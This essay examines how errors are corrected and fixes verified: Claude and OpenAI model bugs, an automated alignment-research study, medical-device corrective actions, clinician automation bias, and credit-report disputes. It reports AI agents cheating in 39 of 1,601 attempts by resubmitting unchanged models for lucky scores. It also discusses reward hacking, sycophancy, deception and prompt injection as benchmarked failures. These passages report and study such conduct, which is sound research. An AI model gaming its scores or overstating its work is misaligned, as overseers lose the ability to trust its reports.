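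Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not see the answers that users complained about. Most users would probably still want to keep this rule. Some evidence can be collected without anyone reading a conversation. A log could record the server, settings and software version without the text, and a program could count unexpected Thai or Chinese characters and report only the total. Anthropic has since added tests for such characters to its deployment process, and it plans to build tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy.

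### How a workaround hid a deeper fault

Anthropic had already discovered in December 2024 that its software for TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when the model should always choose it. Engineers added a workaround that suppressed the symptom without removing its cause.

In August 2025, the engineers found what seemed to be the cause. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. Two parts of the calculation could then give different results for which token was most probable, and that token could disappear. The engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch. They believed this had fixed the root cause, so they also removed the workaround.

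The mismatch was real, but the workaround had also been hiding a second fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations. The fault was hard to catch because it depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, which slowed the software less than it once had.

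A workaround therefore needs its own entry in the correction record, linked to a record of the underlying cause that stays open. The entry for this workaround might have looked like this:

```
WORKAROUND W1  added December 2024
  symptom:      most probable token sometimes missing
  cause:        unknown
                August 2025: precision mismatch, C1
  other causes: not ruled out
  remove when:  C1 is fixed, and the symptom stays away
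                with W1 switched off, for every model,
                chip and batch size in use
```

The removal condition is the most important part because it requires the engineers to show that the symptom is gone without the workaround. In August, they reasoned instead from the fact that one known cause was gone. Such a test might still have missed a fault this erratic, but it would at least have covered the batch sizes at which the approximate method failed.

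Anthropic also reported these repairs as complete before the evidence supported that. Its status page listed both the routing error and the lost-token fault as "resolved" when Willison (2025) quoted it on 9 September, but the routing fix was still a week from completion on the company's own platform. Three days later, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the models with the lost-token fault, after users had reported problems consistent with it. On Sonnet 4, the engineers could not reproduce this fault and rolled back the change as a precaution. A separate status for each model would have distinguished "confirmed and rolled back" from "suspected and rolled back" and "not yet checked".

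Anthropic's account of the causes is much fuller than OpenAI's and includes some of the code, but it contains less detail on verification. On 12 September, the company reported no ongoing issues and said it would keep monitoring, and on 17 September it closed the incident. Anthropic says it has developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken software more reliably, but it doesn't publish their results on the repaired system.

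Whether Anthropic could identify the affected users depends on the bug. It calculated the share of Claude Code users with misrouted messages, so it probably has records that would identify them. A program can easily find stray characters. But when a token is lost, the answer continues with a less suitable word, and nobody can tell from the text whether the fault or ordinary chance produced it. The post-mortem doesn't mention contacting users in any of these groups.

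### Two later reports with better evidence

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three separate product changes. One of them, made on 26 March, was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software delete it at every turn from then on, so the agent kept working without the record of why it had made its earlier choices.

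This change had passed several human and automated code reviews, two kinds of tests and a period of staff use. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. After fixing it, Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on the faulty change again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. A useful test must fail on the old code, and this check applied the same rule to the reviewer, which should flag the faulty change. The result covers only one bug, and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the improved reviewer raises.

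Another change was a line in the system prompt that limited the length of the model's answers. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the length limit in place. This comparison is better evidence for a cause than a coincidence of dates, because the two versions of the prompt differ only in the suspected line. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

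On 23 April, the company reset the usage limits of all subscribers. The deleted reasoning had probably made some people reach their limits sooner, so the reset was a kind of decision correction. It required no look-back to identify those affected, and it included people who had never complained. But subscribers who had lost days of work received the same reset as those who had noticed nothing, and it did not help anyone who had already left. Fortune (2026) reported that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that others felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

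A few days later, OpenAI published *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes a more trivial fault but contains much better field data. OpenAI's models had begun to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. A word is easy to count, and the company reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions. Nerdy answers therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers did.

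This led investigators to the reward signal for that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the signal was higher for answers with these words than for answers to the same problem without them. The habit had also spread to answers outside the personality, probably because later training reused some of the model's own text. OpenAI then did something like an extent-of-cause search and found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also increased, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

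OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. This drop is a proper check of whether that step worked, but it is weak evidence about the deeper fix, which was to remove the reward signal and filter the training data, because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI added an instruction against them to Codex, its programming agent. Unlike Anthropic's 2024 workaround, this instruction addresses a fault whose cause is known and publicly explained. OpenAI also published a command that runs Codex without the instruction, so anyone can check whether the fault remains.

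### Measuring a behavioural failure and its mitigation

Researchers measure sycophancy with benchmarks, which are sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used such benchmarks to test whether AI agents can repair behaviour without much human help. The tests covered ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, unsupported claims and the disclosure of private information.

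For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train a small open model and described the method in writing before seeing any results. Training took about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model, and the agents could see the scores but never the test questions.

Three to five benchmarks defined each failure. The score for a benchmark *b* is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

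closed(*b*) = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

On one benchmark of unsupported claims, the untrained model scored 0.577. If training raised that to 0.80, it would close 0.223/0.423, or 53%, of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives lower scores to uneven results. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%, and a method that makes no improvement on any one of the benchmarks scores zero. Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap by this measure, depending on the failure. At 26%, the failure is mitigated, but most of it remains.

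The study used held-out tests, which were benchmarks the agents never saw. The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on all ten tests. Some tests were more demanding than others. The test for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, used a new setting with software tools, while the test for power seeking used different games from the same benchmark. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, which is a good reason to define a failure by several benchmarks.

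The researchers also tested the selected methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model writes new scenarios for the model under test and a judge scores the tested model's worst behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the scenarios and judged the results, so anything that model tends to miss could affect both the scenarios and the scores. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

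In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent could use Petri's scores throughout, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from an attempt that involved cheating.

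As a correction record, the study is the opposite of the GPT-4o case. It documents the fix and its verification very well, including the exact code. It lists no affected users because nobody outside the experiment relied on the small models. Its account of the cause is weaker. Each description gives a supposed reason for the failure, but the success of a training method does not prove that reason right.

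The approach also cannot start without a benchmark. In April 2025, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so agents using it would have had no score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on hard-to-supervise tasks can contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues avoid much of this danger by choosing failures that others already know how to measure.

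### Side effects that a pass can conceal

To catch damage to other abilities, the researchers tested the models on general knowledge, school mathematics and following precise instructions, with 200 to 300 questions each. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's.

With so few questions, a method could lose roughly 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass. Instruction-following got worse for all ten reported methods, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The method against reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how it is scored, also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Each drop on its own was small enough to be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten instruction-following scores would fall in about one in 1,000 studies. That figure is rough because some of the runs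 share a starting model and all use the same questions.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check "rules out a collapse" but does not certify that abilities are unchanged. Anthropic was less careful in its public summary, where it wrote that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities". The version on the company's research blog, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, also has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Copying the summary into a verification entry would overstate what the tests showed.

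The check is easier to pass with fewer questions, because the intervals are wider. A safer approach is to set a tolerance, say three points, and accept a method only when the data show that the loss is smaller than that. The result of a small test is then "not yet shown" instead of "passed".

Averages can hide damage even when the sample is large enough. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) adjusted the internal calculations of small language models that had to choose between using a tool, asking a question, answering directly and declining. On one model, the adjustment produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions. It spoiled 52 of the 93 already correct decisions it touched, so it must have corrected 107 wrong ones. A record of the net gain alone would not show the 52 new errors.

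Li and Li also checked what the changed decisions became. On another model, two methods had almost the same net gain, but 73% of the decisions that left the original error became correct with one method and 64% with the other. The rest moved to a different error. If a chatbot stops wrongly refusing requests but starts asking pointless questions instead, the fix will look completely successful in a test that counts only refusals.

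### Why the comparison with human researchers is not direct

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic says it does not consider this a direct comparison, because the people had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents could test a method, look at the result and try again.

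The number of attempts also matters because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually high partly by luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the top-scoring method would appear about eight points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

Anthropic's most striking figures are for deception, where it reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure averages six people's single proposals. On the same failure, Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one. A fairer trial would give people the same scores and the same chance to revise, then test every final method once on questions neither side had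 used.

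## Medical AI: corrective-action files and what a correction does to care

OpenAI and Anthropic could decide what to publish about their repairs. Makers of medical devices, which include AI software for diagnosis and treatment, must document how they correct faults, and government inspectors can read the documents. Such a file is usually called a CAPA, short for corrective and preventive action. Unlike a corrective action, a preventive action deals with the cause of a fault that has not occurred yet. The Global Harmonization Task Force avoided the abbreviation in its guidance because readers had wrongly concluded that every corrective action needs a preventive one.

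### The six steps of a corrective action

Clause 8.5.2 of ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for medical device makers, covers corrective action. According to *ISO 13485:2016 REFERENCE*, an online copy, a manufacturer must eliminate the causes of nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement) "without undue delay" and in proportion to their effects. The table applies the clause's six steps to an invented program that flags brain scans with a possible bleed so that a radiologist reads them first.

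| Step | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|
| a) Review the fault, including complaints | A hospital reports that the program missed 9 of 60 bleeds in May; it usually misses 2 |
| b) Determine the cause | A scanner upgrade in April made the images sharper than any in the training data. With the old and new settings applied to the same 200 bleeds, misses rise from 3% to 15% |
| c) Decide whether action is needed | Yes: a missed flag can delay treatment by hours, and 40 other hospitals use this scanner |
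| d) Plan, document and carry out the action | Version 5.1, retrained with 3,000 sharper scans; new instructions tell hospitals to report scanner upgrades |
| e) Verify that the action does no harm | On 5,000 scans from other scanners, misses stay at 3% and false alarms rise from 5% to 6% |
| f) Review its effectiveness | From August to October, the program missed 7 of 200 bleeds on upgraded scanners |

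OpenRegulatory's *SOP Corrective and Preventive Action (CAPA)*, a template for makers of medical software, has a quality officer look for the root cause with the person closest to the issue. The preferred method is the "Five Whys", in which staff ask why something happened, then why that happened, and so on. For the missed bleeds, the last answer might be that nobody had told hospitals to report scanner upgrades. Staff can confirm an answer like that from documents, but they would need a test, such as the comparison on the same 200 bleeds in step b, to confirm that sharper images made the model miss bleeds.

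Step e, the check for harm, covers the device's safety and performance as well as its ability to meet legal requirements, according to the text quoted by the software company Orcanos in *ISO 13485:2016 Sec. 8.5.2* (2020). People seem to forget this step. ISO 13485 Expert, a website for manufacturers, lists the clause's effectiveness check (step f) but leaves out step e. In the invented case, the easiest way to miss fewer bleeds is to flag more scans. The program would then pass step f but make care worse. If a hospital takes 940 scans without a bleed each month, a rise in false alarms from 5% to 15% would move 94 more of them to the front of the queue, ahead of patients who need a radiologist sooner.

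The clause is about preventing recurrence, so it does not cover what the manufacturer should do for the patients whose bleeds the program missed in May. Other parts of the standard deal with faulty products that customers already have. AI software makes it unusually easy to recheck past cases if the hospitals have kept their scans. They can run version 5.1 on every scan the old version left unflagged since April and have a radiologist read any that it now flags. This will not find bleeds that both versions miss, and radiologists will already have spotted many of the others, though later than necessary.

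### How US law adopts the standard

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, used to have its own list of corrective-action steps. FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), which took effect on 2 February 2026, replaced much of the old rule by incorporating ISO 13485 by reference, and added provisions where the standard might conflict with other US requirements. The federal code section *Requirements for a quality management system* requires manufacturers to document a system that complies with the standard, so clause 8.5.2 now has the force of US law, although the code does not reproduce its wording. The standard has separate steps for effectiveness and harm, which the old rule covered in a single sentence.

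FDA also changed its inspections on the same day, according to its page *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*. The law firm King & Spalding explains in *The QMSR Goes Live* that inspectors could always see the corrective actions that resulted from a company's internal audits, and can now ask for the audit records too. Those records could reveal faults that the company found but decided, at step c, to do nothing about, which an inspector could not learn from the corrective actions alone.

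Chen (2026), in *FDA Medical Device Warning Letter Trends 2024–2026*, counts 279 inspection findings about corrective-action procedures in fiscal year 2025, making them one of the three most common kinds of violation. Such a finding means the procedure was inadequate, not necessarily that a repair failed. Companies with unfinished repairs had to adapt to the new rule. MedDeviceGuide describes two manufacturers that FDA inspected in October 2025 under the old rule. Their warning letters arrived after the change and required any corrective action to follow the new rule.

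A different rule, *Controls for closed systems* (21 CFR 11.10), protects the file itself. It requires companies that keep electronic records under FDA's rules to use secure, computer-generated audit trails. Under paragraph (e), these must record the date and time of any operator entry or action that creates, modifies or deletes a record, and changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information". The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record and let FDA copy it. If an engineer changes "9 of 60" to "8 of 60" because one of the scans turned out to show an old injury, the 9 has to stay legible, which an append-only log ensures automatically.

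Paragraph (e) does not require a reason for the change, so a company could comply with it and an inspector might still not know why the number of missed bleeds had fallen. In older guidance, FDA wrote that it did not intend to enforce the audit-trail requirement while it re-examined the rule. The requirement was still in the regulations in June 2026, and even without enforcement, a company that overwrote its correction files would have a hard time defending them.

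### Changes that FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer normally needs FDA's permission again before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can be such a change, so a repair may have to wait while the faulty version stays in use. In December 2022, Congress allowed FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan. FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

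A plan for the brain-scan program might contain this:

```
ALLOWED       retraining on scans from new or upgraded scanners
NOT ALLOWED   detecting anything other than bleeds
TEST DATA     at least 300 bleeds per scanner type, from
              hospitals that supplied no training data
TO PASS       misses at most 5% on every scanner type
              false alarms at most 8%
IF IT FAILS   do not release; keep the results
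```

The size of the test matters as much as the pass mark. A version that really misses 8% of bleeds has about a 3% chance of passing a test with 300 bleeds, but a 28% chance with 60.

FDA authorised an early example, Caption Health's Caption Guidance, in February 2020. The software coaches nurses and other staff who are not ultrasound specialists through a heart scan, telling them how to move the probe. FDA later highlighted the company's use of a predetermined change control plan for future modifications. FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol with the metrics, acceptance criteria and methods for testing later changes. Such a plan is written for expected improvements, so on its own it is only part of a correction record. It can establish which tests a new version had to pass, but there may have been no error, and so no cause to find.

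A plan helps with repairs mainly because the manufacturer sets the pass mark before it has any results to defend. But the manufacturer also chooses the tests before it knows what will go wrong. If the brain-scan program starts missing bleeds in children and the plan doesn't cover age, a retrained version could meet every criterion and still miss them. The manufacturer would still have to go through the six steps.

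### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

Step a depends on somebody noticing the error. With diagnostic software, that person is often the clinician who receives the advice, and several experiments have tested how well clinicians notice such errors.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan each worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

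The group with sound advice scored 84.9% and the group with some faulty advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. Those averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors did not affect scores in those three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. The training may have helped, but every participant had it, so the trial could not measure its effect.

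The trial also cannot show whether a physician who gave a wrong answer had first thought of the right one. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, in which 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, rated whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

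Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the outcome there depended heavily on the citations:

| Physician right, AI wrong | Cases | Physician gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physician thought a citation supported the AI | 23 | 15 (65%) |
| Physician thought no citation did | 25 | 2 (8%) |

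The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because the researchers did not assign them at random. A physician who already finds the AI's answer plausible is probably more likely both to see support in a source and to switch. The numbers are also small. Still, a reviewer who checked the sources looks more careful in a log than one who did not, even though the physicians in this experiment who found support in the sources were the most likely to be misled.

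Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. When later ones were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

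Other studies report much lower figures, partly because they use a different denominator. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. They corrected 477 wrong diagnoses and lost accuracy in 32 readings. Only 12 readings (0.2%) met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error, but the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so harm occurred in 10% of the readings where it was wrong. If an update made the AI wrong in 20% of readings, harm would rise from 0.2% to 2% of all readings even if pathologists adopted its errors at the same rate as before.

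In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and AI advice made them cross the 25% threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. They crossed it in the wrong direction 38 times and in the right direction 29, so by that measure the advice did more harm than good. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

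A decision log for medical AI should therefore record the clinician's initial answer from before the advice appeared, the advice itself, and the final answer. Without the initial answer, an investigator cannot tell whether the AI misled the clinician or the clinician made the same mistake independently. The correction would differ, because only the first case points to a fault in how the software presents its advice.

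Warnings can help reviewers to some extent. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians had access to recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The abstract gives no separate results for the two kinds of warning. If all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the light would presumably be green, which could well mislead physicians in the same way as a supportive citation.

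Clinicians also have to report the errors they notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A hospital that requires a two-page form for each AI error will probably receive few forms, and the manufacturer may take the low number as evidence that its last fix worked.

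Some errors also enter the patient's record. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* cites a deployment in African primary care in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical notes. Correcting such a decision includes amending the notes, because the next clinician will read them.

### What happens after someone corrects the AI

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, published in November 2026, examines what an AI does after a clinician notices its error and tells it. The researchers replayed 300 medical cases in stages: 96 cardiology admissions from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from the US database MIMIC-IV, and 108 teaching cases from several specialties. At each checkpoint, usually a day with new results, an AI system had to recommend tests, treatment and whether to send the patient home, using only the evidence available by then.

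The experiment on corrections had four stages:

1. An AI judge, which was not one of the systems under test, found the first actionable error in a case, such as a clinically unacceptable decision or one with a credible risk of moderate or severe harm.
2. The researchers froze the case up to that point.
3. The same system continued from there for two more checkpoints, four separate times. It received no feedback, an instruction to reject the decision and reconsider, a structured correction, or the same correction in ordinary prose. The corrections gave the problem, the right action and the reasons.
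4. The judge and, for a sample, clinicians scored each continuation without knowing which feedback had come before it.

They scored three outcomes separately. An error counted as resolved if it was gone at the next checkpoint. A recovery counted as defensible if the error was resolved and the whole decision at that checkpoint was at least within reasonable practice, with nothing potentially unsafe in it. New harm was a potentially unsafe problem, unrelated to the original error, that appeared at either of the two checkpoints. A continuation could count as both a resolved error and new harm.

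Clinicians rated 150 events, 50 from each source. Three annotators from a pool of ten scored each event, and senior physicians resolved large disagreements. The rates below are weighted to represent all 508 events in the study.

| Feedback | Error resolved | Defensible recovery | New potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | – | 16.0% |
| "Reject and reconsider" | 24.8% | 15.0% | 19.7% |
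| Structured correction | 73.6% | 56.0% | 30.2% |

The same correction in prose resolved 72.6% of errors, so the format made almost no difference.

Simply rejecting an output did hardly better than giving no feedback at all. Many human oversight systems give the reviewer a button to reject an output, and a log of its use would look like evidence that oversight was working. About a quarter of the errors would disappear after a click, and without a comparison group, the hospital would conclude that the rejections had fixed them.

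A correction with clinical content repaired far more errors than a rejection did, but new potential harm followed it more often. Of the events with a structured correction, 39.6% ended in a safe recovery, meaning that the error was resolved, the decision was defensible and no new unsafe problem appeared at either checkpoint. In another 21.4%, the system repaired the error but a new unsafe problem followed. Safe recovery was still much more common than after a rejection, where the rate was at most 15.0% because only that share of events was defensible at the next checkpoint.

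The researchers' explanation is that a correction can go out of date. Suppose a reviewer tells the AI on Monday to start a blood thinner, and a test on Tuesday shows internal bleeding. An AI that continues the drug because of Monday's correction has fixed one error and made another. In support of this, 21% of new unsafe problems after a structured correction were claims with no basis in the new evidence, compared with 13% after a rejection. If each affected event had one new problem, such claims would account for only about a third of the 10.5-point difference in new harm. The rest may arise because a system that receives a detailed correction changes more of its plan, which gives it more opportunities to make a mistake.

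### How far to trust the scores

The study relies on an AI judge in several places, but clinicians confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 events, so in the others the AI may have received a correction for a decision that was not wrong. The main result doesn't depend on these doubtful events. Among the 84 confirmed errors, a structured correction still beat a rejection by 54 points for resolution and 36 for defensible recovery, and new harm was still 11 points more common after a structured correction.

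The judge rated 50.0% of all the decisions it scored as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. By its scoring, structured corrections in the hospital cases resolved 86.2% of errors and led to new harm in 45.1% of events, compared with 74.0% and 28.0% by the clinicians' scoring. A company that used the judge alone to verify a fix would therefore overestimate both rates, but it would still correctly conclude that corrections repair more errors than rejections do and are followed by more new problems.

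Clinicians' judgment is not a firm standard either. In a pilot, all ten annotators rated the same 50 supposed errors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.28 on whether the decision contained an error and 0.16 on whether it carried moderate or severe potential harm. A different panel might easily have reached a different figure, so a verification entry for clinical AI has to include the panel as well as the standard.

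A model also drafted the corrections. Clinicians rated 72% of them as valid and thought 9% introduced a new risk, so an experienced cardiologist might have done better. Finally, the AI worked from patient records, so it got no result if it ordered a test that the real doctors had not. "Harm" therefore means what might have happened if somebody had followed the AI's advice.

### Why a correct diagnosis is weak evidence of a good correction

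Checking only the final diagnosis would be much simpler, but it would miss unsafe decisions made along the way. The AI systems reached the right diagnosis in 78.6% of the hospital cases, but 55.2% of those successful cases included at least one earlier decision with moderate or severe potential for harm. That share was 76.2% for the US admissions and 39.6% for the teaching cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best system on final diagnoses, got 91.6% of the hospital cases right, and 35.2% of those included a potentially unsafe decision. The most common failure was leaving out something urgent. For example, an AI can leave a drug that prevents blood clots out of the first day's treatment and still diagnose the heart disease correctly on the fourth day.

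The final diagnosis is a poor test of a correction, because the AI often reaches the right diagnosis even when the error remains. If a manufacturer releases a new version to stop the AI from omitting urgent drugs and reports that the final diagnoses are as accurate as before, it has shown at most that the fix did not make diagnosis less accurate. To verify the fix, the manufacturer has to check the drug decisions on the day they were due, and then the decisions that follow.

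Rerunning old cases can also make the wrong version look better. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* includes a comparison in which systems saw each hospital patient's complete results from the start, including tests from later days. The AI judge rated 77.8% of final diagnoses acceptable with the complete results and 77.4% without. But with the complete results, about half of the earlier decisions relied on results that did not yet exist. The share of earlier decisions that already named the final diagnosis rose from 87.4% to 90.9%, while the share that was defensible on the evidence available at the time fell from 69.7% to 41.9%.

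A manufacturer that scored its reruns against the final diagnosis would therefore favor the version that had access to results from after the original decision. To avoid this, the decision log has to record when each result became available to the clinician, and the rerun has to withhold everything that arrived after the decision. The test date is not enough, because a blood sample taken on Monday may not have produced a result until Wednesday.

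## Credit reports: keeping a corrected error from coming back

US credit law starts from one person's complaint about one entry in a file, unlike the corrective-action clause for medical devices. It also covers what happens after a correction in unusual detail, because a wrong entry can come back.

Three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep credit files on about 200 million consumers, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015). About 30,000 lenders, debt collectors and other "furnishers" supply these credit bureaus with data. Lenders use the files, often condensed into a credit score, to decide on applications. Furnishers usually resend their records every month, so an entry that a bureau has deleted can easily be sent again.

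### One disputed debt

In a hypothetical case, a bank refuses a woman a car loan on 20 February 2026 because her credit report lists an unpaid phone bill of $640. The debt belongs to someone else with the same name, and a debt collector reported it to the credit bureau. She disputes the entry on Monday 2 March. *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, the section of the U.S. Code that contains this part of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, sets out what happens next.

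| Date | Event | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The bureau receives the dispute | It must complete a reasonable reinvestigation, free of charge, within 30 days |
| 6 March | The bureau notifies the collector | It has five business days and must pass on all relevant information |
| 27 March | The collector cannot show that the debt is hers, so the bureau deletes it | The bureau must delete or modify an entry that is inaccurate, incomplete or unverifiable, and tell the furnisher |
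| 3 April | The bureau sends her the result and a revised report | It has five business days after finishing |
| 10 April | At her request, the bureau tells the bank about the deletion | She can name anyone who received the entry in the previous six months, or two years if it was for a job |
| September | The collector reports the debt again | The bureau may reinsert it only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate |

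The bureau gets up to 15 more days if she sends further relevant information in March, unless it has already found the entry wrong or unverifiable. It can also stop early if it reasonably decides her dispute is frivolous, but it must then tell her why within five business days.

Most of the detail in her complaint can be lost before it reaches the collector. Bureaus and furnishers exchange disputes through a system called e-OSCAR. According to the law firm Cento Law, the bureau sends the furnisher an electronic form, which the furnisher returns with an answer. The form classifies the dispute with a short standard code, so a two-page letter about birth dates and old addresses may become the code for "not mine". If the collector only compares the name on the form with the name in its own database, it will confirm the debt, because both women have that name. This compares a record with a copy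 of itself, as does rerunning the payslip bank's refusal from its log.

In this case the collector admits that it cannot verify the debt. That is enough for deletion, but it does not prove that the debt belongs to someone else, so the error entry should say why the debt was deleted. If the collector later finds a signed contract, the case can be reopened without treating the first decision as careless.

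If the bureau deletes the entry within three business days, it does not have to forward the dispute to the furnisher or describe how it investigated. She gets her correction sooner, but the collector learns that the entry is gone and may not find out what was wrong with it. For a veteran's medical debt, the bureau must delete the entry without a reinvestigation once it receives proof that the Department of Veterans Affairs is liable for the debt.

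When the reinvestigation of an entry goes against the consumer, she can add a statement to her file. The bureau may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps her write it. Later reports containing the entry must note that she disputes it. If she asks, the bureau must also describe its reinvestigation procedure within 15 days. That description is roughly equivalent to a verification entry in an audit trail, but only people who ask for it will see it.

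### How a deleted debt returns

Bureaus must maintain reasonable procedures to keep deleted information from reappearing. If a furnisher certifies the debt and the bureau puts it back, the bureau has five business days to tell the consumer in writing and identify the furnisher. The consumer therefore learns of the entry after it has returned, and a lender may see it first. The provision also does not require the furnisher to send new evidence with its certification, so a collector that relied on the name alone could certify the same mistake.

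A deleted debt is harder to keep off a report when it returns under a different company's name. Collectors sell debts to each other, and the buyer may know nothing about the dispute. In its lawsuit against Experian, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, alleges that the company did not adequately match entries from new furnishers with deleted ones. The CFPB describes consumers who thought their reports were correct and then saw the same debt under another company's name.

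To recognise a deleted debt, the bureau has to keep some record of it outside the consumer's report, much as the log format for AI agents leaves a tombstone where a record used to be. For the phone bill, it might look like this:

```
DELETED ITEM  D-58, file 20731, 27 March 2026
GROUND        collector could not verify that the debt is hers
MATCH ON      original creditor: Larch Mobile
              original account: ending 9026
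              first missed payment: May 2024
IGNORE        name of collector; balance; type of entry
IF MATCHED    hold the new entry and ask for certification
```

The "ignore" line matters because these details can change. The FTC's follow-up study found two deleted entries that had come back. One was a collection whose balance had grown from $487 to $817, so software that required the same balance would have missed it. The other was an account when the bureaus removed it but returned as a collection, which software would have missed if it required the same type of entry.

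Matching can also be too loose. If the woman later opens her own account with Larch Mobile and stops paying, a rule that matched only on the original creditor's name would hide a genuine debt from lenders. A bureau should therefore test its matching on old debts that are reported under a new name, and also on new debts owed to the original creditor.

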